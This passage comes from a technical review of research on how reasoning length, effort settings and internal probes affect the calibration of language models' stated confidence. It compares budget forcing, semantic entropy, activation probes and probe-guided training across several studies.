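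The experiment used budget forcing to fix the length of the reasoning trace. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *s1* as a way to increase accuracy by using more tokens. The software cut off long traces and extended short ones by appending "Wait,". The model then gave its final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. With a budget of zero, it answered immediately.

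The same 200-token budget can therefore stop a competition problem in the middle of a calculation but prolong a reasoning trace about trivia. In one example, the model was asked which British town or city has the Fitzwilliam Museum. It had already settled on Cambridge when the software added "Wait,". The model then wrote "just to double-check, I" before the budget ran out, and it answered Cambridge with 95% confidence.

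The prompt may also have helped, because it told the model to "constantly reevaluate your confidence" while reasoning and to try not to overestimate it. A trace written under those instructions probably contains more discussion of confidence than an ordinary one, so the same number of tokens might improve confidence reports less in a product without such a prompt.

Podolak and Verma computed semantic entropy following Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who developed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The model answered each question ten times without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini grouped the answers by meaning, and the largest group became the method's answer. If five of seven answers to "Where was Charles Babbage born?" name Cambridge and the other two name London, the entropy is 0.86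 bits. The method's answer would be Cambridge, which is wrong, but the entropy gives some warning.

### What a few hundred tokens changed

With no reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning it reached 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The paper also gives separate figures for the two main types of question at a budget of 200 tokens:

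| Questions | Method | Tokens generated | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| | Stated confidence, 200-token budget | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| | Semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| | Stated confidence, 200-token budget | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
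| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| | Stated confidence, 200-token budget | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

The pooled figure of 0.56 is lower than the figure for either type of question because it also includes comparisons between a right answer about a fact and a wrong answer in mathematics, and the reverse. Those mixed comparisons came out at about 0.50, calculated from the table. Without reasoning, the model evidently didn't lower its confidence enough on mathematics problems, only about a quarter of which it could solve. Within factual questions, its confidence was already somewhat informative.

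The clearest evidence that reasoning improves confidence reports comes from fact retrieval, where AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed (51% to 53%). On mathematics, accuracy doubled, so the model had to tell apart a very different set of right and wrong answers after reasoning. The factual result agrees with Yoon and colleagues' experiment with cut traces, where the same model's AUROC on TriviaQA was higher with the full trace than with none.

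The factual questions mixed obscure questions with ordinary trivia, however, which probably made high AUROCs easier to get. Zeng and colleagues measured R1-Distill's accuracy on SimpleQA at 7.3%, so the 40 SimpleQA questions probably produced more than half of the factual errors here. A model could do well just by stating lower confidence on the obscure questions. This is useful, but it is easier than spotting the errors among questions of similar difficulty. When Podolak and Verma plotted each dataset separately, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers grew with the budget in all five, though the trends were noisy, with as few as 26 questions per plot.

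Even when pooled, the sample has only 126 questions, so a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.84 at about ±0.07. The paper's ±0.04 describes variation across three runs on the same questions. Sampling noise could explain the remaining difference of 0.05 from semantic entropy, but not the rise from 0.66.

Podolak and Verma report that the AUROC on facts kept improving at longer budgets, where the software must often have been adding "Wait,". This is a little surprising, because Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain in calibration from extending finished traces this way. Forced extensions have a mixed record on accuracy too. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of the apparent benefit of budget forcing to the harm from cutting traces short. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a small model trained on a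 budget of 4,000 tokens used more tokens after an added "Wait" without the accuracy gains that longer reasoning normally brings. The instruction to keep re-evaluating confidence may explain why extensions improved the confidence reports in Podolak and Verma's study. But most of the gain on facts came in the first 200 tokens, so the disagreement with Yoon and colleagues concerns a fairly small effect.

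### Better separation, but still overconfident

Podolak and Verma call AUROC a measure of "calibration quality" and conclude that longer reasoning "effectively mitigates" the model's overconfidence. AUROC can't show that, because it depends only on how the confidence scores are ranked, not on how high they are.

The paper's other numbers allow a rough check. With several hundred tokens of reasoning, mean confidence was about 95% on right answers and had fallen to about 80% on wrong ones. Accuracy was 63%, so overall mean confidence was about 89%, or 26 points above accuracy. Before reasoning, this gap was at least 45 points, since mean confidence on wrong answers was then above 80%. The gap shrank mostly because the model got more answers right. Someone who trusted every answer marked 80% or higher would still have accepted many errors.

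### Stated confidence and semantic entropy at equal cost

Semantic entropy used about 218 tokens per question to sample ten short answers, so a fair comparison is with stated confidence at the 200-token reasoning budget. The two methods scored similarly on fact retrieval (0.84 for stated confidence, 0.89 for semantic entropy), but semantic entropy did much better on mathematics (0.86 against 0.73). Stated confidence nearly matched it on mathematics at 3,500 tokens, about fifteen times as many as the short answers used.

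Podolak and Verma argue that semantic entropy has looked better than stated confidence because it used more computation. Their results only partly support this. Over all 270 questions, semantic entropy led by 0.32 when the model stated its confidence without reasoning, and by 0.16 when the budgets were equal. Since half of the lead remained, how the model uses its tokens seems to matter, as well as how many it uses.

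The two AUROCs also describe different answers. The one for semantic entropy covers the most common answer among ten attempts without reasoning, while the one for stated confidence covers the answer the model reached after reasoning. On mathematics, 25% of these most common answers were correct, compared with 56% of the answers reached after reasoning. The few problems that a model can solve without reasoning are probably very easy ones on which its samples agree, which makes them easy to tell apart from the rest. Errors that remain after 200 tokens of reasoning may be harder to detect by any method.

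Even if semantic entropy perfectly ranked the answers given without reasoning, a user would get right answers to no more than a quarter of the mathematics problems. With 200 tokens of reasoning, the user gets more than twice as many right answers but a less reliable indication of which ones are right.

### Sampling when every answer has its own trace

Podolak and Verma didn't test the obvious combination, which is to let the model reason and also to sample it more than once. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Every sample had a full trace. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the majority answer, and stated confidence as the average over the samples that gave it. A third score was the plain average of the two:

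$$C_{\text{combined}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{\text{agreement}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{c}_{\text{majority}}$$

Their AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks, were:

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
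| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Agreement did worse than stated confidence at the same number of samples, the reverse of the ranking in *Read Your Own Mind*. This is partly because agreement between two samples can take only two values, which produces many ties. But Del and colleagues also ran one model, gpt-oss-20b, at high and low effort with equal token budgets, and agreement was much weaker at high effort. The same budget allows many short traces but few long ones, and if the reasoning in each long trace already rules out the alternatives, the samples may all give the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy's strong results with short answers therefore don't carry over to sampling a model that reasons.

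Two samples scored on both stated confidence and agreement beat eight samples scored on either one alone. In mathematics, the combination gained 0.129 over a single stated confidence. Averaging two stated confidences accounts for only about 0.02 of that gain, and most of it came from checking whether the second trace reached the same answer. Podolak and Verma think of reasoning and sampling as two ways of exploring the same set of possible answers. On that view, a second trace would add little if the first had explored the set thoroughly. The model's report after one trace therefore evidently misses a good deal of its uncertainty, even when the trace is long.

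*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) adds little support for this point. In Qwen2.5-14B, stated confidence correlated positively with token probabilities in 15 of 16 settings, but its correlation with low entropy was generally weaker and often negative. The entropy comparison, however, used stated confidence averaged over all the answer options. With four options, that average is 25% whether the model gives 100% to one option and 0% to the others or 25% to each, so a weak correlation is to be expected.

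### A second model reads the trace

If reasoning improves the report because it puts the alternatives into writing, then another model should be able to judge the answer from the same text. Podolak and Verma tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the reader:

1. The reader received R1-Distill's whole trace of about 3,400 tokens and listed the candidate answers.
2. The researchers turned the list into a multiple-choice question, with an extra option for none or unknown.
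3. The reader saw the trace up to a given budget and predicted, with a single letter, which answer R1-Distill would give.
4. The researchers took the reader's probabilities for the letters and calculated their entropy. High entropy meant that the trace left R1-Distill's answer in doubt.

At a budget of 3,400 tokens, the reader's entropy separated right from wrong answers almost as well as R1-Distill's own confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). The absolute rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57. This correlation was low when none of the trace was visible, and it rose along with both AUROCs as the budget grew. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost the entire confidence signal is in the trace, and that the model most likely just reads its own trace and summarises it.

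However, the prompt for the first step had the reader add the correct answer and R1-Distill's final answer to the list of options, even if they didn't appear in the trace. These were the same option when R1-Distill was right but two different options when it was wrong, so wrong answers tended to come with more options. That could raise their entropy and make the reader look better than it was. The AUROC of 0.841 is therefore probably somewhat too high. But this can't explain the whole result, because the list stayed the same at every budget and the reader still improved when given more of the trace.

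A rank correlation of 0.57 also means the two scores could often disagree. They can separate right answers from wrong ones equally well while making different mistakes. R1-Distill's confidence might reflect something the reader couldn't see, or the reader's score might reflect doubts that R1-Distill's confidence did not. Stated confidence comes in coarse steps, which may lower the correlation, but that doesn't show that the two scores measure the same thing. A direct test would combine them. If R1-Distill's confidence only summarised the trace, it should add little to a good reader's judgement.

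Other experiments also suggest that the text contains much of the information. Del and colleagues had a separate pass read the full trace and state a confidence. Its AUROC was 0.704 in mathematics and 0.718 in humanities, compared with 0.732 and 0.700 when the model reported its confidence with the answer. A version that considered only hedging and other signs of certainty did worst in all three domains, so a reader needs more than the tone of the trace to judge confidence well.

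A model's text can predict correctness better than its confidence report. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked models 20 times whether they could solve a question, yes or no, to get a graded score. They then trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from features such as the length of the question and the number of times the model wrote "maybe" or "wait" while making the judgement. The classifier beat the models' own scores on three of six benchmarks. On legal questions its AUROC was 0.788, against 0.474 for the model's own score. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled answers, but word counts wouldn't have added so much if the models' scores fully reflected what they had written.

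### Is there no signal before reasoning?

Podolak and Verma began with two hypotheses. The first is that the model has an internal estimate of its own uncertainty and can put it into words. The second is that it has no such estimate and has to explore possible answers before it can say anything useful about its confidence. They infer from the size of the improvement with reasoning that "there is no latent uncertainty information available for the model".

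In the zero-token condition, this model's confidence reports contain little useful information with this prompt. The model may lack that information before reasoning, or it may have the information but not include it in its reports. The improvement with reasoning is equally compatible with both explanations.

Semantic entropy, which measured the spread of ten short answers given without reasoning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88. This is evidence that the model had information about whether it was likely to be right before it reasoned, because its answers were already more scattered on some questions than on others. When asked directly, the same model stated confidence that was nearly useless across the whole set.

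Podolak and Verma could reply that a model can have a spread of possible answers without having access to it. The spread over complete answers might emerge only when someone samples several of them. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that the model has no such information. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) also gives evidence against it, since simple classifiers recovered semantic uncertainty from models' internal activations "even before generating any tokens".

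Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, often tried to solve it and reported how the attempt had gone. Confidence reports may improve after reasoning for the same reason, since the model then has more evidence about the problem, whether or not it had a usable estimate at the start.

The budgets can't isolate the cause because more tokens meant more computation, more written alternatives, and often a different final answer. A stricter test would fix the answer given without reasoning and ask for confidence in it before and after reasoning. Another would replace the reasoning trace with irrelevant text of the same length. Yoon and colleagues found that removing the alternatives from traces made the confidence reports worse, which suggests that the content matters.

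Podolak and Verma expect their finding to hold for any model that generates text token by token, but they tested only one 32-billion-parameter model from early 2025. They are more cautious in the published version, where they warn that the results may not generalise. Stated confidence is attractive because it takes only a few tokens to produce, but for that model it was least informative when the model could generate no other tokens.

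## Whether models hold a confidence signal before they reason

Podolak and Verma concluded that a model has no uncertainty information before it reasons, but they examined only the model's outputs. If its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) contain such information, training could improve its confidence reports without adding reasoning, which would matter to anyone with a small budget. If they don't, only reasoning or repeated sampling can create a useful estimate.

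The information in a model's activations could also be only about the question. For example, the activations might show that the model usually gets questions about minor politicians wrong, but not whether the name it has just written is correct.

### When the model computes its report

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, a model works out its confidence only when asked for it. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, it automatically evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result in its activations, and looks it up when asked.

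Their main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind, on TriviaQA questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's earlier short answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten confidence levels without reasoning, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the later request for a rating. An evaluation should therefore be found at the line break if the model stores it in advance, but only at the final colon if the model computes it on demand.

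Kumaran and colleagues intervened at single tokens and at particular layers, the 62 successive stages in which Gemma processes each token:

- Steering. They took the average activation for 25 high-confidence answers, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference to the model's activations or subtracted it. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did nothing.
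- Patching. They overwrote the answer with averaged values, and confidence collapsed to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone, at layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered none.
- Swapping. They moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the text was the same, and it fell by more than in swaps between two high-confidence answers.
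- Attention blocking. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came at earlier layers (22 to 28, against 30 to 36).

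The sequence fits cached retrieval, with information going from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. But information can also reach the rating by other routes. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, probably because the tokens in between had already picked up the information. When no later token could access the answer, about 70% of ratings changed, and 40% still changed when only the line break could access it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one.

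The model was also reading an answer that the prompt said it had "previously provided". Kumaran and colleagues treat the activations as identical to those during normal answering, but this would be true only if the preceding text were the same, and the researchers had generated the answers with a different prompt. The experiments show that the model evaluates an answer before anyone asks for a rating, but they are weaker evidence that it does so whenever it answers a question.

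### What the stored evaluation contains

The stored evaluation is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

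A richer assessment is not necessarily more accurate. The average token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The extra 38% is variance in what the model reports, and biases can contribute to it as easily as knowledge can. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* gives a reason to suspect bias, because stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would submit its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right, even in reasoning models.

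Gemma had done very little of the evaluation before it answered. At the last token before the answer, activations explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. Steering, patching and averaging out the activations at that token had no effect on the report. Gemma's report therefore seems to depend on an assessment of the finished answer, which doesn't require a reasoning trace, rather than on a forecast made from the question.

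Kumaran and colleagues repeated several of the tests on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, with traces of up to 1,024 tokens. Patching and swapping activations at the line break again affected the stated confidence. Averaging out the activation there had disrupted the report in Gemma but did not in Magistral, apparently because the trace held the same information. Activations became more predictive of the stated confidence as the trace went on, and by its last token they were about as predictive as at the line break. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that the content of the trace shapes the report. However, Magistral gave about 92% of its answers the highest confidence level, which left little variation to explain.

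### A signal at the end of the question

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. For one prompt, which asked the model only to solve a problem, they trained a linear probe on the activations to predict what share of 50 attempts would be correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance on held-out questions.

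This is direct evidence against the claim that no uncertainty information exists before reasoning. It is less clear how much of that information is about the model itself. A probe trained on labelled questions can learn that certain kinds of problem are hard, and a classifier given only the question text might learn much of the same. Without a comparison to such a classifier, the result shows that the activations contain a usable forecast, but not that the model has special access to its own abilities.

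With another prompt, the researchers asked the model only how confident it was that it could solve the problem. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variance in this stated confidence. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define a direction in activation space. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (1 would mean the same direction).

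Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to orthogonal, so the finding means that the probes had about as little in common as two random directions would. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. Removing all ten directions for stated confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. They conclude that models report confidence poorly because they fail to read out the accuracy signal, not because they lack knowledge.

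They could also change the model's stated confidence by steering along the direction that represents it, which moved Llama-3.1-8B's average on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the model towards it. ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral, and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen.

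These ECE figures aren't comparable with most others, because they compare the average of 50 stated confidences with the share of 50 attempts that were correct. More importantly, the steered model stated a confidence that the probe had already calculated, so software could have displayed the probe's number directly. The experiment shows that the internal estimate is good, but not that the model can learn to report it unaided.

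Miao and Ungar also infer that reasoning through a problem disrupts the confidence signal, which they call a "reasoning contamination effect". The directions for high stated confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when the prompt asked only for confidence (cosine up to 0.26), but opposed when it also asked for a solution (cosine as low as −0.63).

The design can't support that inference. In the joint prompt, the researchers told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. They therefore measured the effect of being asked to do both tasks. They didn't test reports made after a completed trace, so their result doesn't conflict with the evidence that such traces improve confidence reports.

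### Training the report to follow the signal

If a report fails to express information in the activations, training should be able to improve it. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tried this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe on TriviaQA to predict whether an answer would be right, using activations from the point between the end of the reasoning trace and the start of the answer. They then used the probe to produce training data, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation:

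1. The model answered each training question 20 times, with a trace and a stated confidence each time.
2. The probe scored each attempt.
3. Software replaced the confidence figures in the answer and the trace with the probe's score, leaving the rest of the text alone.
4. Another language model rejected traces whose wording no longer matched the new figure.
5. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining traces.

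The trained model states its confidence without any help from the probe. The results for Qwen3-14B, with ECE before the slash and AUROC after it, were:

| Questions | Original stated confidence | Probe | Stated confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 / 0.825 | 0.015 / 0.948 | 0.024 / 0.928 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 / 0.812 | 0.014 / 0.913 | 0.090 / 0.881 |
| NQ-open | 0.436 / 0.705 | 0.078 / 0.826 | 0.137 / 0.796 |
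| SimpleQA | 0.661 / 0.627 | 0.075 / 0.704 | 0.113 / 0.671 |

Only TriviaQA appeared in the training data. Averaged over the other three datasets, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The methods ranked in the same order in a check for bias from missing scores. A variant that gave every attempt at a question the same average score lowered ECE further, to 0.099. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned on traces with the original confidence figures, ECE stayed at 0.522, so the improvement came from the replacement figures. Rescaling the original model's figures to fit TriviaQA gave an ECE of 0.013 on that dataset but 0.274 on the others.

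These results are good evidence that poor expression caused much of the original error, but they don't show that the training has to use a probe. ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence figure directly on whether answers are right, reached an ECE of 0.125 on the unfamiliar datasets and a better AUROC (0.815). However, its confidence figures were less consistent. Among responses that also gave a figure in the trace, 28% had a final figure more than 20 points away from it, compared with 0.1% after probe-guided training.

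Training worked less well, with an ECE of 0.227, when the label was the share of a model's 20 answers that were correct, even though that share was a more accurate estimate than the probe's score. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report what its activations already represent, but can only memorise anything else question by question. Further tests on Qwen3-14B are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

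The signal mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. When Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers got 77.8% of TriviaQA questions right, barely better than a majority vote (77.1%), although at least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of questions.

The confidence signals are less reliable when Qwen makes consistent mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 67%, and the trained model's stated confidence was 69%. The calibration also did not carry over to mathematics. On a benchmark where Qwen got 94% right, the TriviaQA probe ranked answers well (AUROC 0.864) but had an ECE of 0.398.

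A signal that is mostly about the question could exist before the model reasons, as in Miao and Ungar's models. But Xi and colleagues tried their probe at seven positions, all after the reasoning, so their results don't show how much of the signal the reasoning created.

### Cautious wording and internal confidence

In their work on the wording of traces, Gani and colleagues compared the decisiveness of each reasoning step, $D$, with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, $C$, and defined faithfulness as $1 - |D - C|$. They estimated $C$ in three ways. The first measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. The second combined token probabilities with activations and carried information forward from earlier steps. The third was the share of ten new continuations that agreed with the original step. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with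 next-token concentration but only 0.10 with agreement between continuations and the original step.

The most relevant comparison is between two chat models and versions of them fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, this training lengthened Qwen2.5-7B's median response from about 800 tokens to 8,100. Decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but internal confidence barely changed (0.91 to 0.93) on the estimate that includes activations. The overall faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Llama-3.1-8B's responses also became more cautious, with no drop in its internal confidence.

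Wording that is faithful to a model's internal confidence can still be poorly calibrated. If that confidence is too high, extra hedging can bring the wording closer to the model's actual accuracy. QwQ-32B may be an example. On the same benchmark, it got 47% of the answers right, with internal confidence of 0.86 and decisiveness of 0.68. More faithful wording would have made it sound surer, even though more than half its answers were wrong. The comparison is loose because the decisiveness of a step isn't a probability that the final answer is correct. It also fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing hedges from a trace worsened calibration.

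Prompts that asked for faithful wording barely changed the average score. Faithfulness rose towards the end of the trace in QwQ and fell slightly in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Stopping the trace early might therefore affect the two models differently, but Gani and colleagues used only full traces.

### Signals read from unfinished traces

None of these four works varied a reasoning budget. Kumaran and colleagues' main results come from short answers without reasoning, and Miao and Ungar's come from activations before the first word of the response. In the other experiments, the researchers did not deliberately shorten the reasoning traces.

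Two related works read signals from unfinished reasoning traces. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) cut Gemini Flash 3's traces at 90% of their length and measured confidence by the model's relative preference between possible answers. Cutting the traces did not significantly change accuracy, so this was a very mild reduction in reasoning.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe on a forecasting model, EF-8B, that gives an estimate at any point in the reasoning, even before the model commits to an answer. The probe had a lower calibration error (ECE) than the model's final stated confidence (0.044 against 0.093) but almost the same AUROC (about 0.76). The stated figures therefore ranked the forecasts about as well as the probe did. Their main problem was that those above 50% were too high, and rescaling can often fix this kind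 of error in how a model expresses its confidence.

A probe that works on full traces may still fail on shorter ones. When Xi and colleagues applied an early version of Ministral's probe to answers sampled with more randomness, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.100, compared with 0.054 for a probe fitted to those conditions. Qwen's probe transferred without loss. Cutting a trace short also changes the activations a probe reads, so both probes and models trained to imitate them need testing at the budgets where people will use them.

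## Low, medium and high effort settings in commercial models

Many users of a commercial model can choose its effort setting, but most can't attach a probe to it or cut its trace at a chosen token. In notes on an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings to capture "the vast majority of usage".

### o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Mei and colleagues ran an early comparison of effort settings on models from the beginning of 2025, which are now several generations old. They gave four reasoning models questions from five benchmarks and asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 with each answer. The models mostly stated more than 85%, even when they were wrong. Only o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed enough control over the amount of reasoning to compare effort settings. For o3-mini, the researchers used OpenAI's low, medium and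 high settings. Claude took a token budget instead, so they gave it budgets that they estimated would match those three settings. They averaged the two models' results.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and cut ECE by 5.5 points. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose considerably more. Longer reasoning also increased overconfidence in a separate study that varied Gemini's thinking budget on statements about climate.

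More effort made the models state higher confidence, which can explain both the GPQA and the SimpleQA results. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. On GPQA, mean confidence must therefore have risen by about 5 points while accuracy rose by about 11. On SimpleQA, confidence also rose, but accuracy hardly changed. Calibration improved only on GPQA because only there did accuracy rise by more than confidence.

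On GPQA, turning effort down to save money lowers accuracy by about 11 points but confidence by only about 5, so users get about half the warning they should. On SimpleQA, the low setting barely reduces accuracy, and the confidence figures are less inflated.

The models' confidence also varied too little between benchmarks. Across the five question sets, Mei and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and ECE of −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and −0.69 for Claude. These figures are rough, with only five points per model, but they are consistent with models stating similar confidence on easy and hard questions.

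Calibration generally improved with effort in Mei and colleagues' averages, which therefore don't support their abstract's general claim that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". They base the claim partly on SimpleQA and partly on the pooled answers from all five benchmarks, where more answers had a stated confidence of 90% to 95% at high effort and fewer of those answers were right. SimpleQA could account for much of the pooled pattern, because confidence rose there with little gain in accuracy.

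The comparison also may not cover exactly the same questions at each setting, because the models followed the required answer format less often at higher effort, especially on GPQA. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether confidence at low effort is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters most for software that sends doubtful answers to a reviewer.

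### Questions answered wrongly at every effort level

Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort settings. On these, ECE rose from low to high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. They suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought.

Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals the mean confidence. Any rise in confidence on this subset therefore raises ECE, even if the model is well calibrated overall. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right at low effort and states 70% confidence every time. At high effort it gets those 70 and 10 more right, and states 80% every time. Over all 100 questions, it is perfectly calibrated at both settings. But on the 20 questions it gets wrong both times, ECE rises from 0.70 to 0.80.

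The result is still a useful measure of confidence in persistent errors. A user who pays for high effort and gets one of these wrong answers will see a slightly higher confidence figure next to it. Judging whether confidence reports have become less informative would also require the change on right answers. If o3-mini's confidence rose by more than 7 points on those, it separated right from wrong answers by a wider margin at high effort. The subset also excludes questions that a model answers correctly at low effort and wrongly at high effort, where extra reasoning is most harmful.

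### A second pass over the trace

Extra tokens could also go towards checking a finished answer. Mei and colleagues gave the trace and answer to a fresh session of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They didn't ask for a new answer, because they wanted the model to concentrate on the reasoning it had been given. They compared three prompts:

- A neutral prompt asked the model to think about the trace, which included the original confidence.
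- A critical prompt asked it to identify flaws in the same material.
- Another critical prompt left out the original confidence.

The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. On average across the models, the neutral prompt slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE). The critical prompts generally lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA, although the critical prompt that left out the original confidence slightly raised it on StrategyQA.

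The averages hide a large difference between models. Calibration improved in DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but worsened in Claude, whose share of answers at 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. In one example, all three models chose the wrong products for a pair of chemical reactions. On review, o3-mini's confidence stayed at 95% with the neutral prompt and fell to 75% and 80% with the critical ones. Claude found no significant flaws, and its confidence rose from 90% to 95% with every prompt.

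Asking a model to find flaws may simply lower its stated confidence. That would improve an overconfident model's ECE even if confidence fell as much on right answers as on wrong ones, and it could make the model underconfident on an easier benchmark such as StrategyQA. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC here either. Del and colleagues used a separate pass to rate full traces, but its ratings ranked mathematics answers no better than the confidence stated with the answer.

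The reviewer may also have seen only part of the reasoning. Some models don't show their internal trace, so Mei and colleagues asked them to include their reasoning in the response. A model's written explanation can omit alternatives and doubts from the hidden trace. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, these parts of the reasoning improved confidence reports.

### GPT-5 at three settings

A later comparison, from July 2026, used GPT-5, another 2025 model. *ConfidenceBench* contains three runs of the same 200 multiple-choice questions at each setting:

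| Effort | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |

The researchers conclude that calibration broadly tracks reasoning effort, but ECE was almost the same at low and high effort and varied by about 0.01 to 0.03 between runs. The Brier score gives better evidence of a difference. It differed by 0.024 between low and standard effort, and lower accuracy explains only about 0.009 of that gap, through the score's uncertainty term. Since ECE was similar, most of the remainder probably comes from resolution, meaning that GPT-5's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well when it reasoned less. The Brier score at low effort also varied by 0.016 between runs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

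The choice of questions probably made the effect of effort look small. Half of them require facts that reasoning can do little to supply, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Another quarter are calculations that were easy for nearly all the models. Accuracy therefore had little room to change, and the benchmark can't show whether GPT-5's confidence would have fallen appropriately on questions where low effort greatly reduces accuracy.

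### Intervals for numerical estimates

Many practical questions have numerical answers, and a forecast of a number such as next year's sales will almost never be exactly right. Researchers therefore ask for a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a given probability. The researcher sets this probability, called the confidence level, and the model's output determines the width of the range.

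Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. For question $j$, let $y_j$ be that value and $l_j$ and $u_j$ the lower and upper ends of the interval:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } l_j \le y_j \le u_j}{N}$$

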